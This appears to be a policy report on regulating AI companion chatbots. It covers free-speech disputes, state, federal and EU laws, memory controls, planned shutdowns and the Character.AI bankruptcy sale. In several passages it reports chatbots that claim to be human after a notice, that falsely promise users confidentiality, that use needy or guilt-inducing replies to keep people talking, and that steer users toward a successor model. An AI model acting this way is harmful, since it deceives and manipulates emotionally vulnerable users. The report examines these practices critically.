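American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that California's draft ban on sycophancy might violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The committee's staff disagreed, quoting the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that the government violates no one's rights by stopping an AI that is "operating on its own." In a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly suggested that a machine's output may have less protection when no human made the expressive choice behind it.

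Whether a chatbot's replies count as a person's expression depends largely on how closely that person controls them. No one at the company chooses the words of each reply, but someone may have written the instruction that makes a character called Mika tender-hearted and sad. That person could claim to be expressing something through her, as a novelist does. The committee cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who argue that a model can convey people's ideas when a small group has carefully shaped its output. They expect courts to find the boundary hard to draw. Users' own rights may also be at stake, because New York's rules restrict what an adult can hear from a chatbot if she declines an age check.

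The staff also argued that the bill mostly covered abhorrent content for which a human adult would face criminal or civil liability. That is true of sexual messages to children and encouragement of suicide, but not of the later additions on emotion, because an adult who tells a child "I missed you" has done nothing illegal. The limits on memory may be easier to defend, since they restrict how a company uses a child's information rather than which opinions or feelings a chatbot may express.

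Courts have had little chance to settle the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, the judge rejected the company's free speech defence and let the claim proceed under product liability law. The case settled before any higher court reviewed that decision. Defendants in other pending cases are making similar arguments. Under both S9051B and SB 1119, if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force, so New York could lose its ban on personal opinions and keep its memory rule.

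### Twelve states and Congress

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve American states with laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The count includes New York and California because of their 2025 laws, so S9051B and SB 1119 strengthen the rules in those two states without adding to the total.

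All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Ten also give minors extra protection, typically against sexual content, manipulation and emotional dependency. New York's 2025 law was one of the two without such protection, which helps explain why the state passed another so soon. The new limits on memory are unusual, since none of the four principles under which Tobey and colleagues group the laws' duties concerns memory.

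Connecticut's law comes closest to New York's in strictness. It forbids operators from offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, even if the operator has taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Most of the other laws protect minors only when the operator knows or has reason to know their age, whereas New York's new law puts the burden on the operator to show that a user is an adult.

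Several bills on children and chatbots were before Congress in 2026. The CHATBOT Act, which four senators introduced in April, would make vendors build parental controls and raises the question of what consent and memory systems they would need, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require safety by design, parental settings and independent audits. Its sponsor, Senator John Curtis, cited unhealthy emotional dependence as a reason for the bill (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A House bill that Whitford (2026) described in July would require developers to regularly assess the risk of such dependence. Another Senate bill, S. 3062, includes a finding by the U.S. Congress that protecting children from chatbots that simulate human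 interaction "without accountability" is a compelling governmental interest. American courts use that phrase when they decide whether a limit on speech is constitutional, so the bill's drafters probably expected a challenge.

Critics of the federal bills disagree about whether parental control gives families more choice. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), ITIF, a technology think tank, calls the CHATBOT Act flawed but praises its emphasis on parents, arguing that controls can suit different families better than bans can. Mullin (2026) objects to the same bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. California's memory switch can support either view, because it lets a parent allow a chatbot to remember an 11-year-old but gives a 17-year-old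 no way to make that decision for herself.

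## Disclosure, memory controls and planned endings for all users

Adults who have proved their age get few of the protections that New York and California give children. Some laws cover users of every age, but most of these require operators to disclose that users are talking to a machine. Few rules govern what a companion remembers about an adult, whether it acts needy or how it ends. On those matters, adults depend largely on companies' design choices and voluntary promises.

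### Laws that already cover adults

| Law | In force since | Who must get a notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | 5 November 2025 | Every user of an AI companion | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled | Not specified for adults |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Anyone, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction |

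The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by keeping information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and carrying on a dialogue about personal matters. A companion would qualify if it stored the news about Biscuit, asked his owner the next morning how she was coping, and kept discussing her life with her for months. Read literally, the law does not cover a companion that forgets everything after each session, or one that remembers everything but never asks how she feels.

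*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025) requires operators to tell users clearly, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must also have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer people to crisis services. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. Many users will never see the three-hour notice. Character.AI's customers typically spend two hours a day on the platform, according to a federal filing described in Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026).

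The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to notify adults that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI companion probably wouldn't make that mistake, so many operators may not have to notify their adult users. Operators must always notify users they know to be minors. Unlike New York's law, SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

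The European duty falls on providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own name, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that providers must build the disclosure into the design and present it clearly to users no later than the first interaction. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that companion devices and humanoid robots also count as interactive systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* let providers choose how to inform people, so Europe has no equivalent of the three-hour notice.

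Article 50 also requires companies to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. The AI Act defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data such as a voice or a face. A company would therefore need to make a separate disclosure if its companion detects fear in a user's voice, but not if it detects fear only in typed messages.

A character may claim to be human even after the user has seen a disclosure notice. In November 2026, Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several chatbots whether they were human. An Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI answered, "I am quite human, I assure you", and another character, who spoke of travelling through time, also said yes. Users are unlikely to believe that they are talking to Wilde, and such a claim may be harmless in a story that the user knows is a story. It is more worrying when the character has an ordinary name and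 job and the user has talked to her every night for a year. The American laws now in force require operators to notify adults, but they don't forbid the character to contradict the notice.

### Whether reminders reduce attachment

A reminder can correct users who think a companion AI is a person, but most attached users already seem to know it isn't. The participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew that they were talking to an AI system, as did many of the teenagers who posted on Reddit, and some people in both groups still became attached. It isn't obvious how telling them again would weaken the attachment.

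Experiments suggest that it still matters somewhat whether people know a reply comes from AI. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation and read a reply. AI replies made people feel more heard than replies from a person, but people felt less heard when they learnt that the reply came from AI. In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) told 98 people that their online partner was either a chatbot or a person, though a person wrote the replies in both cases. Here, by contrast, talking about feelings helped people about equally whichever they believed they were talking to.

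The experiments measured different things, but both tested what people believed about a single exchange. Neither showed the label repeatedly over months to people who were already attached to a companion. It is therefore a guess that the recurring notices required by the laws work. They may have some effect on a user who has begun to lose track of what the companion is, but they probably do very little for someone who dismisses the same banner every evening.

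Reminders that a companion isn't human could also hurt some people. In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that they may add to the distress of users who already feel isolated. A man who turns to a companion because he has nobody else may take such a message mainly as a reminder that he is alone. The argument is plausible, but it is a warning rather than a measured effect, and it applies more strongly to repeated notices than to one at the start.

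A notice at the start seems worth keeping, because it adds almost no burden and people are entitled to know what they are confiding in. Later notices need better timing. New York requires a notice "at least every three hours", so an operator can show it during small talk after two and a half hours rather than interrupt a user who is describing something distressing at the three-hour mark. A trial could compare no later notices, fixed ones and well-timed ones, and would need to recruit isolated people specifically.

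### European rights over stored memories

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a companion AI's memories are personal data whenever they relate to an identifiable person. Users of any age can ask for a copy, have errors corrected and, in many circumstances, have the data erased. The company normally has a month to respond.

These rights cover more than what the user typed. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a companion's stored impression, such as "User turns to me when she is afraid", is probably the user's personal data, and she could ask to see it. Correcting it is harder, because it is an opinion and she may not be able to prove it wrong.

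The right to move data to another company is narrower. It covers what a person provided, and guidance from European data protection authorities excludes what a company inferred from it. Biscuit's owner could take her own messages in a format that software can read, but perhaps not what the companion had inferred about her or the personality settings that shaped how it sounded. The losses of GPT-4o and Replika's earlier version suggest that she would miss these.

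The main European precedent is the €5 million fine against Luka, the maker of Replika, which Italy's data protection authority announced in May 2025. The authority found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for processing personal data and that its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka also had no check on users' ages, although it said it excluded minors. The authority judged that the age checks Luka added later were still flawed, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

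The finding on legal basis matters most for memory. Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful ground for each purpose for which it uses personal data. Storing the fact that Biscuit is ill so that the companion can ask about him is one purpose, and training a new model on the same conversation is another. A user who agreed to the first has not agreed to the second. Health information, which companions collect a lot of, needs a stronger justification, usually explicit consent.

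The authority did not rule that memory or displays of affection were unlawful in themselves. Its fine also did not help users who had lost a companion. Its original order, in February 2023, had prompted the sudden change that many of them mourned. Regulators may have to act fast when children can see sexual content. When the danger is less urgent, they could ask a company how it will prepare attached users before the change takes effect.

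### Showing users what a companion remembers

For memory to be transparent, users need both a page that lists the stored entries and a way to see which ones the software supplied for a particular reply. If a user asks for dinner suggestions and the reply opens with condolences, she could tap the message and find the entry "User's dog Biscuit has died". The software can accurately list the entries it inserted into the prompt, but it can't as easily identify which ones affected the answer, because a model may use a fact without mentioning it.

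Users had mixed reactions when Yun and colleagues showed them their profiles, and some people like a companion to use a memory without remarking on it. A label on every message would spoil that, so showing the label only on request is better. The drawbacks are modest, mainly some extra engineering and a less magical product. A few users may find it upsetting to read a file of their own fears.

A list of entries still leaves out much of the system. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion they had built and run on Slack for about a month with nine colleagues. They compared what Lita said about itself with what its users believed and what the software's records showed. The procedure classifies each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

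Lita stored facts about each user, a model of each user's habits, and a first-person account of how Lita itself was changing. The habit model and the first-person account were meant to accumulate. A new observation would start with a confidence of 0.3, and each later match would add 0.1. After six observations that someone worked late, the entry should have reached 0.8.

That never happened, because the software looked for matches by splitting sentences into words at the spaces, and Lita's entries were in Japanese, which is normally written without spaces. Every observation therefore looked new. The model of users' habits discarded 73.6% of its observations and never raised its confidence in any of them. Ikeda and Ishikawa did not notice the fault when they tested the companion's self-description, and found it about four months later.

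The nine users could not have noticed it either. They could use commands to list what Lita had stored about them, but not what it had discarded. They rated its memory of past conversations two thirds of the way up the scale, which was fair because the store of facts worked. They rated its understanding of their interests at the midpoint, although the part of the system responsible for this had barely functioned.

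They were more sceptical about the relationship. Only one of the nine agreed that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations. Six described it as someone they didn't really know yet, and one called it a drifting ghost. Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest that people can check claims about a companion's behaviour or their own feelings, but not claims about its internal workings. The study can't show whether a devoted user would be as doubtful, because its nine participants were colleagues of the researchers and showed hardly any attachment to Lita.

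A companion's own statements are poor evidence about its memory. Smalley reports a more serious example, involving privacy, from the federal filing. When users asked Character.AI's chatbot whether their conversations were private, it described itself as a "safe, confidential space" and promised not to share anything without permission. But the company's policy allowed it to transfer personal information in a sale. An operator could prevent this by showing a fixed, checked answer whenever someone asks about memory or privacy, instead of leaving the reply to the model.

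### Letting users edit and delete memories

To delete a memory properly, an operator has to remove more than its entry. If Biscuit's owner deletes the entry about his illness but the original conversation stays on file, the software may extract the same fact again a week later. Summaries and user profiles may contain it too. A good delete button would remove the fact from all of these and warn her about anything it can't erase, such as a backup or a model already trained on the conversation.

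Editing memories is useful even to people with nothing to hide, because memories go out of date and products often fail to detect this. A user who can change "Biscuit is ill" to "Biscuit died in May" avoids a painful question without having to explain the death to the companion. Some of the people Guo and colleagues interviewed wanted this control, but the interviews don't show how many users would use it. When a system saves memories without being asked, as ChatGPT usually does, users are left to check memories they may not know exist.

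The main risk of letting users delete memories is to their safety. A user could delete the record of a severe allergy by mistake, or remove evidence that a companion had encouraged her to harm herself. A warning before deletion is enough for the first problem. For the second, the operator could keep a sealed copy that the companion can't read for a limited time, but should tell users that deleted memories aren't erased immediately.

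### Moods that ask nothing of the user

A companion can have a simulated mood without making the user responsible for improving it, as long as the mood doesn't depend on her choices about the relationship, such as how long she stays, how often she returns and whether she pays. For example, "I'm in a quiet mood today" affects the tone of the conversation, but "I'll be miserable if you go" gives her a reason to stay that is unrelated to what she wants.

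An operator could apply this rule to the number that represents mood, so that bad news about Biscuit can lower it but three days without a message cannot. The companion should not send notifications about being lonely, and when the user says goodbye, it should say goodbye back. Deco's limits on unprompted messages already come close to following this rule, but Miru's reaction to a user's absence would break it.

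The best experimental support for removing a companion's demands on users comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who tested replies that kept people talking after a goodbye but left many of them resentful. Ikeda and Ishikawa also cite research in which dependent Replika users felt obliged to attend to the chatbot's perceived needs. These findings give operators reason to remove the demands but keep the lasting mood, since they don't show that the mood is harmful on its own.

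Some people would lose something they enjoy, since caring for a pretend creature can be fun. Part of an Aibo's charm was that it might not offer its paw, depending on its simulated mood. Users who choose a game in which a character needs care could reasonably keep it, as long as they can pause it without penalty. Operators would also lose some of the extra time users spend out of guilt, so they are unlikely to make this change for commercial reasons alone.

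The law only partly protects adults. China forbids companion AIs from prolonging a conversation when a user asks to leave. The EU's AI Act has banned purposefully manipulative techniques since February 2025, but only if they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A single message in which a companion acts needy will rarely meet that standard, though many such messages together might.

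### Notice, export and a last conversation

A planned ending would give users a fixed date, enough time with the unchanged companion to say goodbye, and a complete copy of what they are losing. The copy should include the transcript, the stored memories and the character description, in a format that other software can read. Users of Soulmate and Qwen had only about a week to save what they could.

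An export can't preserve everything, because the model that produced the companion's manner belongs to the operator. The operator can deal with this by keeping the old version available for a while. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people expected to mourn less if they could go back to the earlier companion. The loss in that experiment was imagined, but Luka and OpenAI both restored old versions after users protested, which suggests that they would have done better to keep them available from the start.

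EU consumer law already offers some protections of this kind. Under a 2019 directive on digital content, if a change harms a consumer's use of a service in more than a minor way, the company must tell her reasonably far in advance. She can then cancel within 30 days at no cost, unless the company lets her keep the unmodified version. The directive also covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data. It is uncertain whether a colder personality counts as harm. For a user who wants the companion rather than a refund, keeping the old version would be much better than cancelling.

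Many participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues wanted a last conversation, but nobody has tested whether a farewell eases grief, and Jibo's scripted goodbye may have added to it. A farewell can also promote the companion's replacement, as when GPT-4o encouraged one user to carry on with its successor. Operators should at least prevent such recommendations.

Giving users time before a shutdown is expensive for a company in trouble. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). At that rate, three months of normal service would cost $24 million to $27 million, roughly the cash the winning bidder has offered for the whole platform. Three months in which users could only read and download old conversations, as Doubao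 offered, would cost far less. Operators could also set money aside for an ending while they are solvent, since a bankrupt company has many creditors to pay and owes its users nothing for their grief.

### What four companies have done

The practices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Replika and Character.AI differ more on endings than on memory.

| Company | Memory controls by the end of 2025 | Notice before a major change |
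|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | View and delete saved memories; turn memory off | None in August 2025; 15 days in early 2026 |
| Anthropic | Read and edit a summary; turn memory off | At least 60 days for developers before a model retires |
| Replika | View, edit and delete stored facts | None in February 2023 |
| Character.AI | Pin messages and write a short memory note | Just under four weeks for under-18s in 2025 |

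ChatGPT could draw on old conversations as well as its list of saved memories, and the list did not show everything it had picked up from those conversations. Deleting a conversation did not delete any memory saved from it, so a user who wanted ChatGPT to forget Biscuit had to delete both. Replika's list of facts was simpler to understand, but it did not protect users against a change in the chatbot's manner like the one in 2023.

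Anthropic has gone furthest in planning for the retirement of models. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights (the numbers set in training) of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, partly because some users value particular models. Preserving the weights makes it possible to bring a model back, but it doesn't give anyone access in the meantime. Anthropic also commits to 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but it makes that commitment to developers who build on the models rather than to a person who has made Claude her companion.

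In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, a change also described in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It did so in stages, reducing teenagers' daily time from two hours over the following weeks before ending access in late November. A gradual ending might soften the loss or merely prolong it, and a comparison with an abrupt ending would have been worth making.

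### The sale of Character.AI

A year later, on 12 October 2026, Character.AI told adult users that it had begun bankruptcy proceedings and hoped to find a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned that it would wind the platform down if no suitable bid arrived. It kept the service running and billing unchanged, pointed users to sources of support, and reminded them that they could export their data or delete their accounts. This notice was earlier and more useful than Qwen's, but it still gave users no date to plan around.

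Character.ai found a buyer at an auction on 1 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the buyer as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which is backed by the investment fund Octave Fund I and bid over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney separately won a $20 million licence that covers some of the technology but not the app or users' conversations. Neither deal is final, as a bankruptcy judge in Delaware is due to consider both on 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

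Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories would move to the new owner along with the platform. Character.AI stresses that it is not selling to a data buyer and that people can carry on without interruption. For someone attached to a companion, this is the best outcome available, because the record, the character and the models stay together. The company also says the transfer will exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. But it can exclude only users it knows to be minors, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 might still be included.

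On 23 November, a week before the auction, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia challenged its terms because, at that stage, they would have let the buyer disregard Character.AI's privacy policy, refuse deletion requests and pass the data on again. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The conversations include talk of self-harm and eating disorders, and some accounts carry risk scores that the company assigned.

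Character.AI's own contracts did little to prevent this. An earlier draft for bidders contained none of the nine conditions that states had set in October for handling users' data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The buyer's first offer, for $10 million, depended on a court order to move the conversations without asking users again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst, told Smalley that the old policy would bind a buyer unless users agreed to change it. Her view conflicts with the attorneys general's reading of the deal. The judge could settle the matter by writing duties to users into the order that approves the sale.

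The court has also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general covered in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The ombudsman will have to interpret a policy that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office calls "ambiguous". Character.AI updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. The office wants to know what the company told users about a sale in earlier versions and whether it gave them proper notice of the change.

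Until the deal closes, a user who distrusts the new owner can export her conversations and delete her account. If the deletion is complete, this protects her privacy, but it also ends the companion. If she stays, she keeps the companion, but a company she doesn't know gets two years of her private conversations. A court could spare her that choice by requiring the buyer to keep the promises that were in force when she wrote them, accept deletion requests, and ask her permission before using the conversations for anything except running the companion.
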